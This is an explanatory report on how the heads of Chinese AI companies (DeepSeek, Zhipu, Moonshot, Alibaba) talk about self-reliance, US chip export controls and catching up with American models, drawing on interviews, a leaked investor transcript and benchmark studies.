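# How the Heads of Chinese AI Companies Speak of Self-Reliance and Catching Up with the United States

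## Who is speaking, and what counts as nationalist framing?

DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are four Chinese companies that build large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. When their founders and executives discuss this work, they often talk about how far China trails the United States, whether Chinese companies can manage without American chips, and what China ought to contribute to the world's technology after decades of using it. Nationalist framing here means presenting a company's work as a service to the nation or as a measure of the nation's standing. It need not involve hostility to another country, since a chemist, for example, can want her country to win more Nobel prizes without resenting any other.

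### The companies and the people who speak for them

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded the fund in 2015 and spent its profits on more than 10,000 Nvidia chips before American restrictions took hold, according to CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise*. He started DeepSeek in 2023. The company became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model it said matched American ones at a fraction of the cost. Liang rarely gives interviews, and he has few shareholders to please. The Herald Business' *China's AI 'big four'* put his stake at 84 per cent in July 2026 and his voting rights close to 100. The state is now also an owner, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

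Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, is its co-founder and chief scientist, and Zhang Peng speaks for it as chief executive. Its GLM models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, listing in Hong Kong. By mid-July its market value was $65 billion, on 2025 revenue of $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the US Commerce Department. A valuation that far above revenue rests on expectations, and Tang and Zhang's statements about the future contribute to those expectations.

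Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023, after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and internships at Google and Meta. The company has about 300 people working on its Kimi models, and it drew international attention in July 2026 with Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model in the world. Mint's *The brains who powered China’s surprising AI leap* emphasizes that Yang was Tang's student at Tsinghua, so when Zhipu and Moonshot agree, their views may not be independent.

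Alibaba is a shopping and cloud-computing group listed in New York and Hong Kong, and its Qwen models are one business among many. Joe Tsai, a co-founder, became chairman in September 2023, when Eddie Wu became chief executive. Wang Jian founded the cloud arm in 2009 and later took charge of Zhejiang Lab, a research institute backed by the provincial government. Lin Junyang was technical lead of Qwen until he left in early 2026, so his remarks before then come from an engineer at the company rather than someone who set its strategy.

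### The chip controls, 2022 to 2026

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, comes mostly from specialised chips, and American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the best ones. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed slower chips that fell just under the limits, and in October 2023 the department tightened the limits to cover those too. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts.

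In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration also put Zhipu on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports need a licence, and issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a scheme to ration advanced chips across most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and has now formally withdrawn it, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) recounts. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, but it allowed them again that summer. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, while chips from the next generation, Blackwell, remained barred.

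These rules left a large gap because they governed where chips went, not who used them remotely. Chinese companies rented computing in Southeast Asia instead. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against it. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of computing, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold, equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), is small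 for a company training a leading model.

The rule took effect on 19 November, and operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, so its full effect will not be clear before 2027. One early sign is a Reuters report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Zhipu has delayed its releases because of a shortage of advanced chips.

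The export controls have hurt Chinese AI companies without cutting them off from advanced chips. People Graylin met in Shanghai in July described Huawei's AI chips, the main domestic alternative, as about two generations behind the leaders. He concluded that top Chinese models were still trained largely on Blackwell-class hardware abroad. But Graylin and colleagues also report that Zhipu trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips.

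### What the state means by self-reliance

The Chinese phrase *zili ziqiang*, "self-reliance and self-strengthening", names the policy goal that China should control at home the key technologies a foreign government could otherwise withhold. The idea is much older than the AI chip controls. In 2018 American sanctions nearly shut down ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Within weeks, according to Kristy Loke's part of the Shanghai reports, Xi Jinping told scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for". The Communist Party leadership wrote self-reliance in science and technology into its development strategy in 2020, and Xi applied the phrase to AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025.

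Self-reliance, as Chinese policy uses the term, still allows for dealing with foreigners. Loke describes a debate after the ZTE affair over which parts of the chip supply chain China had to bring home, and she says it ended in favour of making core technology domestically while keeping links with innovation abroad. Xi's speech at the 2026 Shanghai conference centred on openness. An executive can therefore praise self-reliance and buy every Nvidia chip he can get without defying the policy or contradicting himself. The term is also easy to repeat for companies that the state regulates and sometimes partly owns, so we can infer little about a speaker just from its use in a speech.

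### Four kinds of claim

"Nationalist" covers too much to be useful when sorting quotations. Four narrower kinds of claim do the work better. The example sentences are invented.

- A catching-up claim is about how far Chinese AI is behind the United States and how the gap will close. "We are a year behind the Americans, and better training methods will bring us level."
- An independence claim holds that a Chinese company can or should do without foreign chips, software or models. "By 2028 we will train everything on chips made in China."
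- A contribution claim holds that China should add to the world's technology, or is already adding to it, instead of only using it. "The next idea that every laboratory copies should come from one of ours."
- A rivalry claim holds that one country must beat the other, or that the other's success is a danger. "If the Americans get there first, we will pay for it for a century."

Catching up and rivalry are the hardest framings to tell apart, since both compare two countries. It helps to ask whether the speaker could be satisfied if the United States also did well. Someone who wants China to draw level could be, but not someone who thinks an American success endangers China.

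A quotation can contain two of these, and some quotations contain one without being nationalist. "Our model is six months behind OpenAI's" compares two companies. The comparison becomes national when the speaker treats the company as representing China. A manager who says that the firm is moving to Huawei chips may only be describing which chips it can buy.

### How far behind Chinese models are

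Outsiders can check claims about catching up. The newest independent estimate is from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Tom's Hardware reported in late November 2026 that Epoch AI put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic. Epoch AI has also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

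The gap has probably widened a little since. Anthropic has released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. The "nine months" in the Tom's Hardware headline is a projection, not a measurement. It assumes that tighter chip rules and new defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs) slow the Chinese companies down. A fair estimate for the end of 2026 is about seven months, and the gap is more likely to be larger than that than smaller.

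CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. It found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December overall, a gap of six months, but in hacking skills matched an Anthropic model only four months old. CAISI is independent of the Chinese companies but is part of the American government department that writes the export controls, though its results are close to Epoch's.

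Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave around 3 per cent in October and called it the lowest on record. Such figures can be true alongside a lag of half a year, because scores bunch together on tests that top models have nearly mastered. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.5. On a private CAISI test that has models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7 and 78.0 respectively.

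The companies' own figures tend to make their models look better than they are. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test.

Even the length of the gap is hard to measure, because models appear at intervals and a Chinese release seldom matches an American one exactly. In the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that one can count from the American model scoring just above the Chinese one, from the American model just below it, or between trend lines fitted to each country's models. Counting from the model above makes the gap look too short, and counting from the one below makes it look too long. scaling01 prefers the trend lines.

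The date of a claim matters as much as the measure. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. An executive who claimed near-parity in July had a far better case than one who claims it now. Americans are no more careful about this. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that people have talked of China "catching up" for the past year, while evaluations kept showing it behind.

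### How good the sources are

The fullest statements come from long interviews in Chinese, especially Liang's 2024 interview with the outlet Anyong (called Waves in some English versions). These interviews are the best evidence of how a speaker thinks, because follow-up questions draw out reasons as well as slogans. But they are edited, the interviewee may have checked the text before publication, and most English readers know them only in translation. Liang also gave his interview before R1 made him a national figure, so it cannot show what he would say now.

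Translation can change the substance of a statement. In July 2026 Tang sent Zhipu's staff a memo about the company's aims for the next two years. CNA reports that he is aiming for the next high ground in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The Herald Business reports that he aims to build the infrastructure for it. The two reports therefore differ on whether Tang promised a scientific advance or a construction programme.

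That memo is a second type of source, the internal letter leaked to the press. It shows what a leader wants employees to strive for. It is weaker evidence of private belief, because the chief scientist of a listed company has to expect a leak, and this one reached newspapers in at least two countries. A leaked transcript of Liang talking to investors is more likely to be candid, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a transcript is complete, and what investors wanted to hear may have shaped what he said.

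Statements in state media are the hardest to interpret. CNA took Yang's praise for China's way of training talent from Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's party committee. Such an article shows what a speaker is content to have published under his name. Readers can infer very little from what it leaves out, since an editor may have cut a complaint about chips or praise for an American laboratory.

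English-language stage talks, which matter most for Tsai, need no translation, and the speaker's words can be checked against a recording. The listeners are often foreign investors and customers, who have reasons to want a calm account of Chinese ambitions, and we can't tell from these talks what the same executive says to officials in Hangzhou. A claim therefore deserves more weight when the speaker has made it to both audiences.

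## What does DeepSeek's founder say about China and the United States?

Most of what the public knows about Liang Wenfeng's views on the two countries comes from two interviews, in May 2023 and July 2024, and the transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, which leaked two months later. At the time of the first interview, he ran a hedge fund with a new AI offshoot. By the second, he had set off a price war among China's largest technology companies, and by 2026 investors valued DeepSeek at about $54 billion.

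### May 2023: curiosity, and little about the nation

*The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), by the journalist Yu Lili (于), was Liang's first public interview, given after more than a decade in business. Yu interviewed him for Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. High-Flyer, the hedge fund, had just named its AI company DeepSeek, and Yu wanted to know why a firm that trades by algorithm would build large language models.

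Liang said that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could attempt next. He had conjectures to test, including that human thinking is essentially a language process and that human-like intelligence might therefore emerge from language models. He also wanted to understand GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, while replicating it. He attributed his stock of 10,000 Nvidia chips to curiosity, comparing it to a piano that a family buys because they can afford it and are eager to play.

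The American chip controls were seven months old by then. Liang did not bring them up, even when Yu asked how he had obtained Nvidia's A100 chips before some cloud companies did. He said his team had started planning for the new chip early.

Liang came close to national matters in two remarks, but neither presented DeepSeek as a service to China. Yu mentioned investors who thought that suitable researchers might exist only in laboratories such as OpenAI's, and asked whether he would recruit abroad. Liang replied that ability and creativity matter more than experience in the long run, and that China had plenty of candidates. He also said that innovation is expensive and wasteful, so it happens only once an economy has developed far enough. He hoped that a few people and companies would not monopolise the technology, but he didn't say that they were American.

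This silence is only modest evidence about what he thought, because most of Yu's questions were about money, hiring and management. Still, a founder who saw his company mainly as a national project would have found chances to say so, especially when Yu asked about foreign talent.

### July 2024: originality and imitation

DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024 and charged one yuan per million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu cut their own prices. Yu interviewed Liang again that July, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an annotated translation of the interview. This time she repeatedly raised the contrast between American invention and Chinese application, and asked why DeepSeek had designed a new model architecture when most Chinese companies copied the one used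 in Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

Liang estimated that the best Chinese work might be behind the best international work by a factor of two in model structure and training dynamics, so that a Chinese laboratory needed twice the compute for the same result. It might also be behind by a factor of two in data efficiency, which meant it needed twice as much training data and the compute to process it. Together, the two gaps would require four times the compute, because training compute is roughly the compute spent on each piece of data times the number of pieces.

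He gave no measurements for either factor and said "might" both times, so the figure of four is an informed guess. Most people measure the gap in months, but he measured it in wasted compute and attributed it to Chinese methods. Engineers can work on better methods with the chips they already have, and he said DeepSeek was doing this.

People often say that Chinese AI is one or two years behind, he told Yu, "but the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation." If that did not change, he said, China would always be a follower. This reasoning seems right as far as it goes, because a laboratory that copies faster may cut its lag from two years to three months but still needs someone else to go first. By this standard, the estimates from Epoch AI and CAISI of how many months Chinese models trail do not measure what matters most, and a Chinese company could catch up on every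 benchmark and still lack originality.

Liang said that Chinese companies had hardly taken part in real innovation in information technology for more than thirty years. They treated Moore's law, the steady increase in what a chip can do, as something that fell from the sky, and lay at home for 18 months until better hardware arrived. Now they were treating the scaling law, the finding that models improve predictably with more compute and data, the same way. Yet generations of people in "Western-led tech communities" had worked to make that progress happen, he said. He thought China should gradually become a contributor "instead of freeriding" as its economy developed.

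DeepSeek's founder used Nvidia as an example of what China lacked. He saw its lead as the joint result of a whole Western community of engineers and firms, rather than the achievement of one company. That community can see the next generation of technology coming and has a roadmap for it. He thought Chinese chip projects struggled because they had no such community and got their information second-hand. He therefore saw contributing as also being in one's own interest, since people who work at the frontier learn where it is moving before anyone publishes.

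Liang's reasons for releasing DeepSeek's models openly were similar. He argued that secrecy protects a company only for a while, and that even OpenAI's could not stop others from catching up. DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, he said, and engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", and said that contributing earned respect. He did not say whose respect he meant, but he had just explained that V2, though quite ordinary by American standards, surprised Silicon Valley because a Chinese company had joined "their game" as an innovator.

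### Confidence, talent and chips in 2024

In Liang's view, a lack of confidence and of knowledge about how to organise talented people had held China back. He said capital was not the problem, and pointed to the profits of ByteDance and Tencent. When ChatGPT appeared, he said, Chinese investors and big companies decided that the gap was too wide and turned to applications.

Liang's best evidence was his own V2 team. Nobody on it had returned from abroad, and most were new graduates, doctoral students or people a few years out of university. He conceded that the world's top 50 researchers might not be in China, "but perhaps we can train such talents ourselves." The team's work shows that researchers trained in China could produce an architecture that impressed American specialists. But DeepSeek also had a hedge fund's profits and its stock of Nvidia chips, which most Chinese start-ups lacked,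 so the team's success can't show that confidence was the main thing missing elsewhere.

He said that bans on shipments of advanced chips were the obstacle for DeepSeek itself, and that money had never been the problem. This is his only complaint about American policy in the interview, and he did not comment on American motives.

Liang directed most of his criticism at his own country. He recalled growing up in a small city in Guangdong in the 1980s, the son of a primary school teacher. In the 1990s, when money was easy to make there, parents would visit the house and say that studying was useless. He said they have since changed their minds. He thought society would come to value difficult research too, once people had seen some researchers become rich and famous. Liang's framing is nationalist in the sense used here, because he treats DeepSeek's work as a test of whether China can originate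 anything. But he wanted to persuade Chinese people, and he asked them to admire how Silicon Valley works and to work the same way.

### Is the 2026 transcript genuine?

DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in 2026, in its first funding round open to outsiders, according to Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese affairs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, put in 20 billion yuan of that himself. He spoke to the investors online for about four hours, on 20 May according to OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. Sinocism has published a translated version of the meeting. A PDF presented as the record of the meeting spread through the Chinese industry on the night of 22 July.

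DeepSeek had still not confirmed the leaked transcript on 22 October, when EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reviewed whether it was authentic. The same article cites the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, which said that an institution involved in the investment had verified the record. Reporting from before the leak also suggests the transcript is authentic. In June, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI to investors the month before. Tencent's technology news service also helped spread the text, and Tencent had little reason to pass on a forgery because it had invested 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek.

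The transcript is probably genuine, but its wording is often unreliable. Someone has replaced a company's name with asterisks, and many errors look like the work of speech-recognition software. In one exchange, an investor asks about catching up with the level of "MILES" and "office". These are probably the Anthropic models Mythos and Opus, since another investor refers to "O4.7" in the same context and Opus 4.7 was then a current model. If so, Liang told his investors that matching Opus was a fairly certain target and that matching Mythos was only a goal. The Low Down, a newsletter that translated part of the discussion, instead takes "MILES" to be DeepSeek's own training software. The transcript's figures and main arguments deserve some trust because they recur in different parts of a long discussion, but a single striking phrase deserves less.

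Liang had reason to be frank, since the moderator had asked the investors not to pass on sensitive details, especially the number of chips. But he also had reason to overstate his lack of hardware, because he was about to spend the investors' money on it.

### How far behind, and with how much compute?

News reports disagree about how far Liang said China lags behind the United States because he gave several figures. Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技), in *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the best lines, gives 12 to 18 months, and other reports give 6 to 18. In the transcript, he says 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12. He then sums up by saying that China is two years behind and does the job with a twentieth of America's compute, but in the next sentence he changes the two years to "one to two". He was thinking aloud, and his estimates range from six months to two years.

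CAISI's test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro found a lag of about eight months, near the bottom of that range. Two years is longer than any gap Epoch AI has found since 2023, possibly because Liang was also thinking of American models that the public could not use. Elsewhere in the meeting he said that DeepSeek would end up close to the models then on the market, but that a larger unreleased one was still well ahead.

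Liang also said that DeepSeek should in future cut its lag to six months or three, and might overtake the Americans in selected areas. He called overtaking them across the board unrealistic while total compute differed by an order of magnitude. He spoke of reaching his target with "a fraction" of American compute, but the Chinese phrase he used suggests something like a third or a fifth, so the target depends on a much larger share than today's twentieth.

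At another point he was more optimistic, saying that Chinese models should be able to replace foreign ones within the year using current methods, though that would not yet be AGI. The prediction has failed, at least for demanding work. The year is nearly over, and the best Chinese model still scores far below the best American one on the Artificial Analysis index.

Liang's 2026 figure of one twentieth doesn't show that Chinese laboratories have lost the handicap he described in 2024, when he estimated that they needed four times the compute for the same result. The 2024 estimate compares two laboratories working at the same time, whereas the 2026 figure describes a laboratory that reaches the result a year or two later, when published methods have reduced the compute everyone needs. Liang himself said that one benefit of being behind is having more time to find clever methods.

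He blamed the remaining gap almost entirely on compute. He said the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, while the largest Chinese models use tens of billions. He gave no source for the American figure. Training a model as large as the American ones, he said, would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting earlier experiments. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 chips from the much older H generation, and most of those had only just arrived. He said DeepSeek could not afford such a model even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* also reported that he saw the main gap with the United States as access to resources, not technical know-how.

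DeepSeek's founder thought Chinese and American researchers hardly differed in talent, because they came largely from the same group of people and chance had decided who went abroad and who stayed. Where Chinese researchers were weaker, he blamed a shortage of chips, which had limited how many experiments they could run.

### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's grave

In 2024 Liang said that Nvidia's chips were easy to copy in theory, but that Nvidia's moat stayed wide because building a team and catching up with the next generation took so long. In 2026 he told investors that this moat was crumbling. He was referring to CUDA, the software programmers use to write code for Nvidia's chips. So much existing code depends on CUDA that customers who bought chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers have long struggled to use them.

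Liang gave three reasons for the change. First, AI can now write much of the code that a rival software system needs. Second, TileLang, a high-level language in which DeepSeek was rewriting its code, lets programmers do quickly what used to take a great deal of work in CUDA. He put the loss in hardware performance at one or two per cent. Third, CUDA had to stay compatible with Nvidia's graphics cards for games, but AI chips are now a bigger market than gaming and makers are designing them separately, so the old software matters less.

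He said that DeepSeek had already trained a model on Nvidia chips with almost none of Nvidia's software, and now had to repeat the process on Huawei's chips. He predicted that within a year everyone would see that the software for Chinese chips worked, and that only production capacity would be lacking. He thought capacity would probably stay short in 2026, 2027 and 2028, but doubted that it would still be the obstacle in five years. He called changing people's minds about Chinese chips perhaps a "historic mission", the most patriotic phrase in the transcript. In the same passage, he said that Nvidia was "digging its own grave".

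He probably meant that Nvidia's absence was creating competitors for it, though the remark is a little unfair because Nvidia does not write the export rules. He explained that Nvidia's chips would be hard to replace in a normal market where he could buy them, but since nobody could get them, everyone had to make Chinese chips work.

His figures for Huawei's hardware are less encouraging. He said that four of its 950 chips do the work of one GB300, and that they arrive two years later. He also said that Huawei's large clusters could fully replace Nvidia's, and that it wouldn't matter if they cost twice as much. The two statements are compatible if he meant that enough Huawei chips wired together can do any job that Nvidia's can. But OKDIARIO points out that he did not say how he got the four-to-one ratio, or whether it applied to training models or running them. Huawei's roadmap scheduled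 the training version of the 950 for the last quarter of 2026, months after the meeting. He also said that matching the GB300 order for an American-sized model would take 200,000 Huawei chips, and that the 16,000 allotted to DeepSeek equal about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Both figures appear to be calculated from the same ratio, so they don't confirm it.

Liang's claim of independence is about what China will be able to do, and he would still rather buy from the American company Nvidia. He said that nearly all the machines due in the following months were Nvidia's, and that he would gladly spend the entire investment on chips within half a year if enough were for sale at a reasonable price. He described 16,000 Huawei chips as too few to matter much, since they could train a model of the current size but not the next one. He was buying them mainly to help Huawei get its software working. He also hoped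 that DeepSeek would never have to design its own chips.

Part of his forecast, which runs until May 2027, already has some support. Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips, which suggests that the software is usable. Zhipu has also reportedly faced delays because it lacked advanced chips, which fits his view that supply is the tighter limit.

### From contributor to low-cost producer

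The transcript shows that Liang had changed his mind since the 2024 interview about what was holding China back. In 2024 he said that China lacked confidence, and he ruled out capital as the cause. In 2026 he hardly mentioned confidence, and said that lower investment was one reason for the shortage of compute. R1's success may explain part of this change, since Liang no longer needed to argue that Chinese engineers could invent things after the model startled Silicon Valley. Costs had also risen. DeepSeek could say that money was no problem when it trained V2 on a hedge fund's profits, but not when it worked out the cost of a model as large as the largest American ones.

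His view of China's place in the world had also changed. In 2024 he wanted the country to escape its reputation for applying other people's inventions. In 2026 he told investors that he expected Chinese companies to be the largest producers of AI, with the most electricity and perhaps the most chips, and to sell something nearly as good as the American product for less, as they do in other industries. Asked where China might be stronger than the United States, he named cost and product design and doubted that China had any broader structural advantage, according to The Low Down's translation. Cost and product design are close to the strengths that Chinese companies were already known for under the old stereotype.

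He still wanted DeepSeek itself to do original work. Its next problem was continual learning, which means getting a model to keep learning after training, as a new employee does in the first months of a job. He said nobody had found a working method. But he no longer presented such work as something China owed the world. He said open release came from "very great goodwill towards this world", and he wanted the results to be useful to humanity. He was even willing to help Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot reproduce DeepSeek's models.

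Liang consistently described AGI as DeepSeek's goal. In 2023 he gave it as the reason for founding the company, and in 2024 as the reason for redesigning the architecture. In 2026 he laid out a route to it, from today's agents through continual learning to models that help build their successors, and finally to robots. He treated users and revenue as by-products of this work.

| Kind of claim | May 2023 | July 2024 | May 2026 (unconfirmed) |
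|---|---|---|---|
| Catching-up | Replicate GPT-4; no country named | Four times the compute for the same result; the real gap is originality | Six months to two years behind on a twentieth of the compute; target of three to six months |
| Independence | None | China needs its own technical community behind its chips | Software for Chinese chips proven within a year, enough supply perhaps within five |
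| Contribution | Share results widely; no country named | China should stop freeriding | Open models for everyone; China as the cheapest large producer |
| Rivalry | None | None | None |

### The missing rivalry claim

The last row of the table depends on some judgement, because a few lines in the transcript are combative. The remark about Nvidia's grave is about a supplier losing customers. Liang also predicted that American companies would face Chinese challengers, but his argument was about prices. He reasoned that whoever wants a large share of the profits from AI will lose to someone content with less. OpenAI had expected to dominate the world and would meet competitors who charged less, many of them Chinese, and a Chinese company that grew greedy would be undercut at home in the same way. Liang called being content with less restraint, and *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising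 philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) singles out this quality as unusual in a technology founder. Liang never says that China must win or that an American success would endanger it, and he said that DeepSeek was not even considering competing with the Americans at their largest scale.

An investor spoke of China's hardware in more patriotic terms, as a mission the country was bound to accomplish, and asked Liang whether data centres built now would soon be out of date. Liang replied that one could write off Nvidia's chips over five years and Huawei's over three at most. He then said it was simply a fact that China was behind in compute.

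He may say other things to officials, or someone may have cut harsher remarks before the text spread. Such cuts seem unlikely, because whoever prepared the text left in the chip counts that the moderator had asked everyone to keep private. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reads the minutes as showing a man with an unusually personal view of the world, less attuned to shifts in politics than his peers. His reply about depreciation fits that reading, as does his answer to another investor, who asked whether DeepSeek might model itself on Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory. He said DeepSeek had to support itself because "the government won't give me a single cent", although a state AI fund contributed one billion yuan to the round.

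## What do the heads of Zhipu and Moonshot say?

Liang Wenfeng speaks so rarely that a single interview has to represent a year of his thinking. The heads of Zhipu and Moonshot speak more often, to investors, other researchers and state newspapers, sometimes within days of each other. Comparing these statements gives some idea of how much their talk of self-reliance and catching up with the United States depends on the audience.

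### Zhipu's origins and the Entity List

Tang Jie said at a summit in January 2026 that his laboratory at Tsinghua was doing well internationally with knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked entries, when it put that work aside in 2019 and moved everyone to large models. He said Zhipu was founded the same year to turn the university's research into a business. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates his account in abridged form and adds that Zhipu focuses on serving state customers.

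Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, told Xueqiu, a Chinese platform for investors, that OpenAI's GPT-3 convinced his team in 2020 that a turning point had come. "The technology did not originate with us, but we caught up quickly," he said in the undated conversation, which Geopolitechs published in English as *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*.

On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine related companies on the Entity List. In one sentence of the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official gazette, officials said they did so because the companies were advancing China's military modernisation through advanced AI research, but named no project or customer. Under the rule, officials are to refuse any licence application by default.

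The Edge Malaysia reported that Zhipu had replied on WeChat late the night before. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* prints the statement in both languages. The company said that the decision had no factual basis, and named its models since 2020, including one with 130 billion parameters that it released openly in 2022. It said the listing would not materially affect its business because it had mastered the core technology of large models from end to end.

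Zhipu claimed independence in its models, but this doesn't address the main difficulty. The Commerce Department had restricted goods and technology from abroad, and chips are the most important of those goods for an AI company. Zhipu did not mention them in its statement.

The company also said nothing about American motives. A WeChat blogger quoted by Geopolitechs was much angrier, writing that the United States wanted to seal off Chinese technology and that if Huawei could cope, so could Zhipu. Zhipu's only patriotic note was some pride in giving tens of millions of Chinese users a homegrown assistant. It promised to keep taking part in global AI competition, a phrase that became the softer "global AI arena" in the English version.

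### Zhang Peng's "full-stack independence"

Zhang spoke about chips three months later. In April 2025 Zhipu became the first of the six start-ups known in China as the AI tigers to begin preparing for a stock-market listing. zhangxinyue (2025) reported in *Zhipu AI Kicks Off IPO Race as OpenAI Tightens Global Lead* that Zhang stressed the company's "full-stack independence" across computing platforms. Zhipu's models were compatible with chips from Huawei's Ascend line, Hygon and Sunway, and with dozens of other Chinese processors, and he said that American export controls would not materially affect operations. Only "full-stack independence" is a direct quotation, so the paraphrased remarks may be less precise than what he said.

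A model can be compatible with Huawei's chips and still depend on Nvidia's. It may have been trained entirely on Nvidia chips, since training a large model demands far more of the hardware and software than running one. Zhipu's later training run on Huawei chips supports Zhang's claim, but the company's reported chip shortage makes his assurance about business look less credible.

He had an obvious reason to give that assurance of "full-stack independence", because people thinking of buying shares in a company on the Entity List will ask where its next chips are coming from.

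In the Xueqiu interview, Zhang described compute as one of several bottlenecks that come and go. He said researchers had worried about it for a time, but then Nvidia had kept producing more chips. He did not mention that Zhipu could no longer buy them freely. He agreed with the interviewer that China's large internet platforms could outspend Zhipu on compute, and treated this as a matter of money. Liang, by contrast, told DeepSeek's investors at length how few chips he had. Both men were speaking to investors, but Liang was explaining what he would spend their money on, while Zhang was explaining why Zhipu could compete with richer companies.

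### Tang Jie's listing-day letter and the AGI-Next summit

Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and closed up 13 per cent. In an internal letter that became public the same day, Tang wrote that Zhipu aimed to become a global leader in large language models in 2026, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026). He announced a new model, GLM-5, and a research unit called X-Lab, which would look for new model architectures and might also work on hardware. He wrote that the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, was showing its limits in handling long texts, in memory and in updating what a model knows.

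Two days later, Tang spoke in Beijing at AGI-Next, a summit he had convened and Tsinghua and Zhipu co-hosted. The other speakers included Yang Zhilin, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team, and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tencent. DeepSeek did not attend. A well-known Chinese technology blog published a transcript, and ChinaTalk translated about half of it.

Tang told this audience that "our gap might still be widening" was probably the truth, because American models were mostly still closed, though people excited by recent Chinese releases might think China had overtaken the United States. He said Chinese laboratories were playing in open source to make themselves feel good.

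Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models. The best American models are closed, so customers can pay to use them but cannot download them, and some are never released. China therefore leads rankings of open models partly because the strongest American models are excluded. That is a good argument against complacency, but it doesn't show that the gap is growing. Outsiders such as Epoch AI and CAISI can test closed models once they are on sale. They can't test unreleased models, and Tang gave no evidence about those.

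His guess has still proved fairly accurate, because the gap had probably grown a little by the end of the year. Zhipu has not become the global leader on any broad measure.

The letter states an aim and the speech an estimate, so they do not strictly contradict each other. The plan behind them is also the same. At the summit Tang again called for new architectures and for models that remember and keep learning. He said more scaling would still bring gains, but a laboratory might spend one or two billion on it and get very little back. He proposed measuring how much intelligence each unit of investment buys. He was sure a new approach of this kind would appear in 2026 and hoped it would come from Zhipu, "but it might not."

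Tang expressed a doubt to the researchers that did not appear in the listing-day reports. His candour deserves some weight, because he was the chief scientist of a company that had been public for two days, and shareholders could also read the transcript.

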